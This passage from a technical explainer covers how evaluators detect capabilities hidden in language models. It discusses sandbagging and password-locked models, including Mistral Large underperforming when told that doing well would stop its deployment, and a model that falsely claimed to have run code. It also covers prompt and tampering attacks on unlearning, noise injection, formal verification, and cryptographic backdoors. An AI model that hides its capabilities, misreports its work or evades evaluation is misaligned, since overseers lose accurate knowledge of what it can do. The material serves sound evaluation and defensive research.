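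Recombining activations avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that also works on activations but approaches the rare output in stages. Each stage keeps roughly the 40 per cent of samples closest to producing the output, copies them and varies the copies. Twenty stages correspond to a probability of 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered.

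The best method depended on how much each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination beat the new method because its upward bias helped it avoid them. An evaluator worried about missing a dangerous capability may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

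Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of nearly 50 per cent. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the activations their method finds, like soft prompts, may not correspond to any real text. They treat the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. No one has shown that the methods work on large models or on behaviours longer than one token.

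### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a related problem in much larger models. A developer may test a thousand queries before release, while users send billions. Even if no test query produces a behaviour, each one has some probability of doing so, called its elicitation probability. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries.

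Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extends the trend. Under the pattern they assume, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln(highest probability) by the same factor. In this made-up example the factor is 2, and the evaluator has measured only the first two rows:

| Queries | −ln(highest probability) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
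| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A behaviour that almost never appears in the test can thus become likely in use.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, including on queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the probability of a specific harmful output, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

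Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. If a model is locked with a password and none of the test queries contains it, the trend across them can't be used to predict the password's effect. They contrast their method with optimisation, which can miss behaviours by searching the wrong space or failing to reach the best solution. Optimisation can also find cases too rare to come up in ordinary use. The two approaches rest on different assumptions, so using both is more informative than using one alone.

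### Why a low probability doesn't exclude a working prompt

The probability of a behaviour under an input distribution D is the sum of D(x) over all the prompts *x* that produce it. If an evaluator knows that this sum is below ε, then no prompt with D(x) greater than ε produces the behaviour, but any individual prompt with a smaller probability still could.

That excludes very little. Under a uniform distribution over two-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000, each prompt has a probability of just under 10⁻⁹, so a proof that the behaviour's probability is below 10⁻⁹ would still allow one prompt to produce it. To exclude every twenty-token prompt, the evaluator would need a limit below about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹¹. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimating whether a catastrophic behaviour could occur. In principle this covers a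 behaviour that only one password triggers, but the estimate would have to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁰ from zero, and the existing experiments stop at 10⁻⁹.

Someone who knows the password types it every time instead of drawing prompts from the evaluator's distribution, so for them the behaviour's probability may be close to 1.

Even small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated this rate for open models on fixed queries. They sampled from a version of each model steered to give harmful replies more often, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. They also had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to get past the safety training. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the original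 wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most effective rewording, a factor of 300 million. For the same query to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from zero to 14 per cent.

The smallest of these figures are uncertain because Angell and colleagues could check their estimates directly with only 10,000 samples per query. But the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies within fewer samples, so the differences are real. An evaluator who tested only the original wording on Qwen would have estimated the probability of a harmful reply as zero.

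A search can also miss a capability by sampling too few replies per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of 313 queries when it always chose the most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random replies to each query, 74 per cent of the queries got at least one harmful reply. A reply that appears once in 10,000 attempts doesn't show a reliable capability, but it may give a search a starting point. A search that checks only one reply per prompt would usually discard the prompt that produced it.

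### What an evaluator can report

Suppose an evaluator runs GCG 300 times from random twenty-token prompts, for 500 rounds each, and no prompt passes the success check. They can report that the search made at most 76.8 million tests and found no success. They can also report, with 95 per cent confidence, that another run with the same optimiser, objective, budget and distribution of starts would have less than a 1 per cent chance of success. Both statements need to come with the details of the search, including the success check, the number of replies per prompt and the position of the free tokens in the input.

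Researchers whose gradient search fails can't meaningfully report what percentage of the space they explored, or claim that no twenty-token prompt works. They could test every possibility only if the prompts were very short or the vocabulary was tiny. If they also test a million prompts drawn at random from some distribution and all of them fail, they can add that fewer than about three in a million prompts from that distribution work. An estimate of a rare output's probability is likewise meaningless without a stated distribution of inputs.

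The evaluator should list every search they tried, including abandoned ones, and describe how the runs ended. If they estimate the chance that another run would produce a new result, they should explain which results they counted as the same. It also helps to report whether the loss was still falling in the final rounds. If it was, the runs may have failed because they were too short, and 300 more of the same length would probably fail too.

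## Checking a search against hidden capabilities and fine-tuning

When a search doesn't find a capability, an evaluator can run the same search on models known to have a hidden capability and count how often it misses. They can also fine-tune the model under evaluation and see whether the capability then appears. The negative result is more convincing if the search rarely misses known capabilities and fine-tuning doesn't bring out the capability either.

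### How little a few test models show

Suppose a search succeeds on all eleven locked models in a test. The formula for failed restarts then gives an upper bound on *p*, the fraction of hidden capabilities of this kind that the search misses:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24.

A search that finds the hidden capability in all eleven models could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss almost a quarter of such capabilities.

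| Test models | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 11 | 0 | 24% |
| 11 | 1 | 36% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation treats the test models as independent draws, which they rarely are. Le and colleagues used the same kind of training to lock all eleven of their models, which come from three architecture families. If models from one family tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to three than to eleven. At three, the bound rises to 63 per cent.

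The bound also covers only hidden capabilities of the same kind. Setting an activation's coordinate to its honest value recovered at least 94 per cent of the hidden performance on all eleven of those models but none on the circuit-broken one, a failure that could not have been predicted from the eleven successes.

Password-locked models may be a poor stand-in for models with other hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that theirs are badly suited to testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist such methods. They also note that they trained the underlying model to be good at the task before locking it. This may have made the skill easier to elicit than in a model without that training.

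### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Fine-tuning can miss capabilities too, so it needs the same kind of test before an evaluator uses it to check a prompt search. Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and MMLU, then fine-tuned them without the password. The example answers used for fine-tuning came from GPT-4 or from reference solutions.

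On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU, which is multiple choice, took a few hundred. An MMLU answer is only one letter, so it contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

Training on one subject often unlocked others. A model trained on demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered its performance in the other areas, even when each area had its own password. Results on MMLU varied more by subject.

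The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they were with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning could therefore understate the ability of a model that is better than the best available demonstrator.

An evaluator who can only check answers can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the locked model wrote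 random tokens, because no sampled answer ever succeeded, and a prompt search can fail for the same reason.

Most of these locks came from briefly training a finished model, which may make them unusually easy to undo. The researchers therefore also trained small 18-million-weight networks to be locked from the beginning, using a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many demonstrations, but fine-tuning still worked.

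### One demonstration in an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a more realistic test of fine-tuning, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. In the game, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two without knowing the password or how the first team had trained the models.

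For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could write prompts and read activations but could not train the models or use gradients. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for suspicious improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they recommended for deployment, Cedar, was hiding its abilities on several tests.

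The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. For each test, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem and fine-tuned on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose to at least the level it reached with the password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the test where a second model, Oak, underperformed, but it also worked there when the researchers tried it after the game.

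Even so, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training also raised the scores of honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A small model that the auditors knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning test, and gained just as much on that test after training on a programming transcript. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration taught the models moves they could repeat to win, and most scored nearly 100 per cent.

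Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its score on a set of computer-security challenges by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The difference could be skill that the password didn't unlock, or something Oak learned from the demonstration. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, so part of a small gain may be luck.

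The demonstration's subject also matters. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its scores on the security challenges and tic-tac-toe. Oak held back only on the security challenges, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its security scores. An evaluator who can't produce a correct demonstration of the suspected task may therefore miss a narrowly hidden capability.

### Prompt attacks and tampering on the same models

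The locked models show whether fine-tuning finds a hidden capability, but not how fine-tuning compares with a prompt search on the same model. Che, Casper and colleagues made that comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using models from which they had tried to remove knowledge. They applied eight removal methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions per method at different stages of training. They also included one publicly released model, for a total of 65.

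The researchers tried to recover the knowledge with eleven methods. Five changed only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, a search guided by token probabilities, a language model that wrote prompts, and a prompt written by hand. The other six, which they call tampering, changed the model's internal state or weights. Of these six, two optimised changes to embeddings or activations, one deleted some of the weights, and three were forms of fine-tuning.

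The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing scores about 0.25. Each row gives the version that best combined losing this knowledge with keeping general ability.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
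| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit-broken models, did best overall. Prompt attacks recovered only 0.02 of the lost 0.44, or about 5 per cent, while tampering recovered 0.40, or 91 per cent. Testing with prompt attacks alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the technique had removed nearly all of the knowledge.

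In the prompt attacks, GCG ran for only 10 to 50 rounds, at most a tenth of the 500 that Zou and colleagues used, so a longer search might have done better. Each attack also had to find one prompt that worked for every question, which made the search harder but kept the prompt from supplying individual answers.

The prompt attacks also may not have missed anything. The evaluator of a password-locked model knows that a working prompt exists, but for the rerouted model there may be no such prompt. Fine-tuning shows only that most of the knowledge was still in the weights, or close to it. Whether a working prompt exists matters little if the weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model, but it matters a great deal if people can only send the model text.

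### Using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Che and colleagues propose using tampering, such as fine-tuning, to estimate what future prompt attacks might achieve. The estimate is conservative if fine-tuning raises the score at least as much as any prompt would. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

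Fine-tuning usually does at least as well as prompting, which makes sense because a change to the weights can in principle imitate the effect of a prompt. But a few steps of training may not find that change, and prompting sometimes does better. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and tampering only 0.71. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning generally did not beat a private multi-turn attack.

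The 65 models are also closely related, since they all descend from one original and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. The comparison also covers only the prompts that the attacks found. If all the prompt attacks missed a much better prompt, fine-tuning could beat them on every model and still underestimate what the model could do with that prompt. The password-locked models are reassuring on this point, because their best prompt is known. On the eleven that Le and colleagues tested, fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 per cent of what the password unlocked.

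Fine-tuning also gives an evaluator information that a second prompt search may not. Across the 65 models, the gains from different prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. A model that resisted one attack usually resisted the others, so five failed prompt attacks are much weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. The tampering results were less correlated with one another and with the prompt attack results.

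However, a result on one test may not carry over to another. The increase in a model's WMDP-Bio score after tampering did not strongly predict its performance on a different biology evaluation from the institute.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

However, fine-tuning may teach a model the capability it seems to reveal. If so, a prompt search that did not find the capability may not have missed anything.

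Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers or general encyclopaedia text, not on the test questions. Some of the papers covered hazardous topics and could have taught the models relevant facts. But a single training step on 64 extracts from the non-hazardous papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight removal methods. Those extracts contain at most about 33,000 tokens, and one step on so little text about other topics is very unlikely to have taught the models that much hazardous biology.

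In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a cleaner test. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that a removal method was supposed to have erased, then tested them on other such facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. For information learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before the removal. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so the models must still have had them.

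This design works better for facts than for skills, because an evaluator can choose facts that are unrelated to one another, whereas practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

For skills, the amount a model has to learn from the examples is a useful clue. Donoway and colleagues measure it with a quantity called excess description length. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and L the final model's average loss on new examples. After one pass through *n* examples,

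EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

The sum is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers one at a time, if they have the same model and update it the same way after each answer. Subtracting nL removes the part the final model still couldn't predict. The remainder is the useful information that training moved from the examples into the weights.

Suppose we have two models and 100 examples. Both models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.2.

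| | Losses during training | Sum | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden skill | 2 on the first three examples, then 0.2 | 25.4 bits | 5.4 bits |
| New skill | Falls evenly from 2 to 0.2 | 110 bits | 90 bits |

A comparison of the scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models, but the second absorbed far more information.

A low figure does not prove that a model had a hidden skill, because one example can sometimes teach a simple rule. Something similar happened in the tic-tac-toe demonstration. A model may also improve sharply early on just by learning the expected answer format.

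*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports using learning speed as a clue. In its experiment, a model fine-tuned to match medical terms with their code numbers learned the pairs it already partly knew more accurately than the others, and it learned the better-known of those pairs sooner.

An evaluator can judge what counts as fast by training a control model that lacks the capability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for hidden behaviours. They also restricted the training by updating only a random fraction of the parameters, then divided the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after updating all of them.

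One of their test cases was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. An earlier large-scale prompt search had found prompts that make it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5 per cent of the numbers, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing when they trained too few numbers, and the difference between the behaviours disappeared when they trained all of them.

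Unrestricted fine-tuning can teach a model so much that we can't tell whether it already had the capability. Kane and colleagues tested behaviours that any of these models could produce, such as an angry reply, so we don't yet know whether the method works as well for skills. They also did not compare it with other auditing methods in a realistic setting.

### Random noise in the weights

Random noise contains no information about a task, so it can't teach a skill in the way that demonstrations can. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added it to models' weights in the hope of disrupting whatever made them underperform before it damaged the skill itself. They tried about 100 noise levels, repeated the whole series five times with new random numbers, and reported

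φ = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise.

Honest models usually had a φ close to 1. Models prompted to fail often had a φ between 1.2 and 2.6, and two password-locked models reached 3.1 and 5.0. In another experiment, Mistral Large received a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. Without noise, it solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems, while two versions with noise solved all 30.

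Le and colleagues tried noise on their eleven password-locked models in 2026, and it recovered only 0 to 3 per cent of the hidden performance.

Part of the contrast may come from how the two teams measured success. If noise raises a locked model's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent and its unlocked accuracy is 80 per cent, φ is 5, but the noise has recovered only 21 per cent of the lost accuracy. A model that answers wrongly on purpose can also score far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so noise that turns its errors into random guesses produces a high φ without bringing back any knowledge.

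Taking the best of about 500 attempts raises φ further. Suppose a locked model guesses on 100 four-option questions, and each noisy version makes new guesses. The best of 500 versions will score about 38 per cent by chance, which gives a φ of 1.5.

Neither point explains the Mistral Large result or the φ of 5.0, since both come from mathematics problems that a model can't solve by guessing. The type of underperformance probably matters as well. Most of the models that Tice and colleagues tested underperformed because a prompt told them to, and that may be easier to disrupt than underperformance learned in training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports tests, run after the auditing game, that support this. The average ratio was about 2 for models that a prompt had told to underperform, compared with 1.094 on tasks where a trained model held back and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well.

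Adding noise takes little compute, and a large improvement on problems whose answers can't be guessed is good evidence of a hidden skill. Without such an improvement, an evaluator learns very little.

### Why fine-tuning failed on circuit-broken models

Fine-tuning also fell well short in one of Le and colleagues' tests. It recovered at most 19 per cent of the hidden performance of their circuit-broken models, although the password still unlocked nearly all of it. These models had gone through representation rerouting, which fine-tuning largely undid in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

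One difference is that the circuit-broken models also had a password lock underneath the rerouting. Fine-tuning could overcome either obstacle alone. It recovered 90 per cent or more on models with only a password lock and raised accuracy by over 30 percentage points on the model with only rerouting. The two together may be much harder to undo, because training that partly repairs the activations brings no visible improvement while the lock is still in place.

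The training differed too. Che and colleagues tried several combinations of data, learning rate and number of steps, and reported the best result for each model. They trained on passages of up to 512 tokens, whereas the main task in the other study was multiple choice, where a correct answer is a single letter. Model size may also matter, since the rerouted model had 8 billion weights and the circuit-broken ones about 1.5 billion. The experiments differed in all of these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

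Even the best tampering attack raised the accuracy of the TAR model in the earlier table by only 8 points. The attack may have missed knowledge the model still had, or the model may have lost that knowledge, since it had also lost much of its general ability and struggled to write fluent text. An evaluator can't tell which from the failed fine-tuning alone, because this model has no password that would reveal what it can still do.

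Fine-tuning is also a gradient search, over weights instead of prompts, and it can miss capabilities for similar reasons. An evaluator using it as a check should try several kinds of training data and learning rates, and should first confirm that at least one set-up works on locked models, including circuit-broken ones.

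## When absence can be proved for every input

An evaluator who finds a working prompt has proved that one exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that prompt. A claim of absence is about every prompt at once. If Z is the set of allowed prompts, the two claims are

some z in Z brings out the capability;

no z in Z brings out the capability.

A failed gradient search can't prove the second claim, however many times the evaluator restarts it.

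Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves claims about every input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a verifier as a program that looks for a counterexample and, ideally, either finds one or proves that none exists. GCG can find a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists.

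### What a proof needs

The evaluator has to define the set of inputs exactly, including the number of free tokens, their positions and the fixed text around them, because a proof for twenty free tokens doesn't cover twenty-one.

The behaviour needs a test that a computer can apply without judgment. "The model's next token is 56" is such a test, because it holds exactly when the model scores "56" above every other token. "The model gives useful help with a cyberattack" doesn't qualify, because someone has to judge what counts as useful.

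The test must also exclude prompts that supply the answer, for example by requiring a single prompt to work on at least 90 out of 100 questions. A two-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 30 bits, far too few to encode 90 unrelated answers.

Finally, the proof has to bound the model's performance over the whole set. If M is the best score that any allowed prompt can reach, then

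best score found by a search ≤ M ≤ upper bound from a proof.

The evaluator can rule out the capability if the upper bound is below the passing score. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses a similar pair of bounds, one from a proof and the other from a gradient attack, to check whether an edit has removed a skill from a small model. If the two bounds are far apart, either the attack is weak or the proof is loose.

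### Testing every prompt

The simplest way to prove that a capability is absent is to run the model on every allowed prompt. The table is based on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a million tests a second, a rate that would require a large cluster for a model with billions of weights.

| Free tokens | Possible prompts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 billion | 17 minutes |
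| 3 | 33 trillion | 1 year |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 33,000 years |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁷⁶ years |

At a thousand tests a second, trying every combination of two free tokens would take about 12 days. With the 100-question test, the evaluator can drop a prompt after its eleventh wrong answer, so if nearly all prompts fail early, the work grows about elevenfold rather than a hundredfold.

Testing every combination of two free tokens is feasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and Wu and Hilton ran their small models on 4.3 billion prompts. Testing every combination of three tokens is barely feasible, and faster computers won't make twenty feasible. A complete test of short prompts is still useful because it rules out one-token and two-token triggers at the tested position with certainty.

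### Pushing a whole region through the network

A verifier can cover more inputs than anyone could test by working with ranges. It starts with a range for each input and, layer by layer, computes a range for each neuron that is sure to contain every value the neuron can take. The last layer gives a range for the output.

For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the verifier calculates a neuron's upper bound using the top of each input's range if the weight is positive and the bottom if it is negative. It uses the opposite ends for the lower bound.

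Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the neurons compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Each neuron has a range of −2 to 2. The output adds them together, so the interval method gives it a range of −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The interval method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. When y₁ is 2, both inputs are 1, so y₂ has to be 0, but the interval method still allows y₂ to be 2.

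Suppose a capability appears only when the output is above 3, and no input raises it that high. The interval method still can't prove that the capability is absent, because its upper bound on the output is 4. Methods like this are sound, meaning they never certify a false claim, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify a true one. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the capability is present.

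The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region. If it handles x₂ from −1 to 0 separately from x₂ from 0 to 1, the upper bound falls to 3 in both halves, and with four pieces it falls to 2.5, which proves the claim. But a prompt of twenty tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers has 81,920 inputs, and splitting each range in two would produce 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ pieces.

CROWN, a widely used alternative, keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs. In the example, it produces the formula 2x₁, which gives the exact range. The advantage grows with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in networks with 256-neuron layers, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 with four layers and about 790 with six.

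Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that methods like CROWN, which bound one operation at a time, add up separate worst cases that can't all happen together, as the interval method did with y₁ and y₂. Ataei's method bounds these effects jointly. Its bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every attention head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty, but they cover only single heads, not the whole model.

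For a claim about text, the region also has to contain the embeddings of all allowed tokens. The smallest box around these embeddings contains many vectors that match no token, so a proof for the box would rule out the capability for soft prompts inside it as well as for text. The relaxation gap can make such a proof impossible. If a vector that matches no token brings out the capability, the claim is false for the box even if it is true for every real prompt.

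### The size of model that verifiers can handle

Verification methods are still far from handling the models that evaluators care about. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Its experiments used small classifiers, including TinyBERT, that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

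Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported results for all of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to 0.002. They certified this for 45 of 50 inputs when considering only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of the 50 when considering the full vocabulary. Part of the calculation is an estimate from samples, doubled for safety, so these results are not quite strict proofs. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, they certified only attention patterns in an early layer, which took about 45 minutes per input.

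The regions are also tiny. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the only real prompt in each region is the one the researchers started from. The certificates cover small changes to that prompt's embeddings, but no other text that a user could type.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define larger regions that contain the synonyms of each word in a sentence. Because verifiers can't yet carry such a region through a full language model, Ladner and Althoff checked one layer at a time and built a new region at each layer from the activations of altered sentences.

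A researcher can also change the model to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a version of GPT-2 in which a simple program replaces one of the model's mechanisms, and gives proofs about that mechanism over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proofs don't apply to the original GPT-2. An evaluator could use this approach only if the developer was willing to release the modified model.

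### Proofs about every input to a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved results that cover every possible input to a model. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all and compare shorter proofs with the exact result.

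The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the models work. The models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. Gross and colleagues used the models' structure to show that a model gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. They then had to check only the simpler sequences, assuming the worst-case order of the numbers.

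| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tightening the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking the simpler sequences cut the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Simplifying further lowered it much more. One of the short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy, even though the models were almost always right.

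Gross and colleagues trace the weakest bounds to small errors that build up. Each simplification leaves out a little of what the model does. If nobody knows how the omitted parts interact, the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way, even when they mostly cancel out in the real model. Gross and colleagues expect the same problem in larger networks.

These proofs also put a lower limit on how well a model performs a task, while an evaluator worried about a hidden capability needs an upper limit. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent average accuracy allows wrong outputs on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it couldn't rule out a trigger that works on only one of them, but the complete test could.

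### Why exact verification is hard

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact verifier for these networks and tested it on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the paper also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula made of short clauses. A ReLU network can encode such a formula. It takes the variables as inputs, and its output is positive exactly when the formula is true. Proving that the output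 is never positive then means proving that no setting satisfies the formula.

This also explains why proving absence is so different from proving presence. A working input is a short proof of presence that anyone can check, but there is no known kind of short proof that always exists when no input works.

Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard, even when only two tokens vary over boxes. If the evaluator instead lists the allowed token substitutions, the exact worst case for one head can be computed efficiently. That result doesn't extend to a whole model, which has many heads in many layers.

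No one knows whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, which is the P versus NP question. Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Since 3-SAT formulas can be written as networks, the hypothesis supported the view that exact verification needs close to exponential time.

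In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. This removes a premise from arguments that exact verification must take exponential time, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences of the hypothesis could still be true even though the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

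The algorithm has given verifiers no practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

NP-completeness is also a worst-case result. It means that some networks are probably very hard to verify, including ones built to encode difficult formulas, but a particular trained network may be much easier, as the small transformers were.

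### Behaviour hidden with cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find.

The result's assumptions depend on what the tester can see. If the tester can only query the model, the result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme, so breaking one wouldn't refute it. If the tester also has the weights, the result covers only two kinds of simple network with randomly chosen features. For the first, it assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which is true if some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For the second, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique,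 a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Continuous Learning With Errors relies on general lattices without that structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for cryptography based on them, so the assumption behind the theorem stands. Even for module lattices, the attack needs far too much computation to run, and Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) confirms that it doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

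Goldwasser and colleagues consider a trainer who deliberately hides the behaviour. Their theorem doesn't show that ordinary training hides capabilities this way, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. A cryptographic lock gives no useful signal when a key is only partly correct, and the parity results suggest that gradient training has trouble learning such functions from examples. Part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained into language models.

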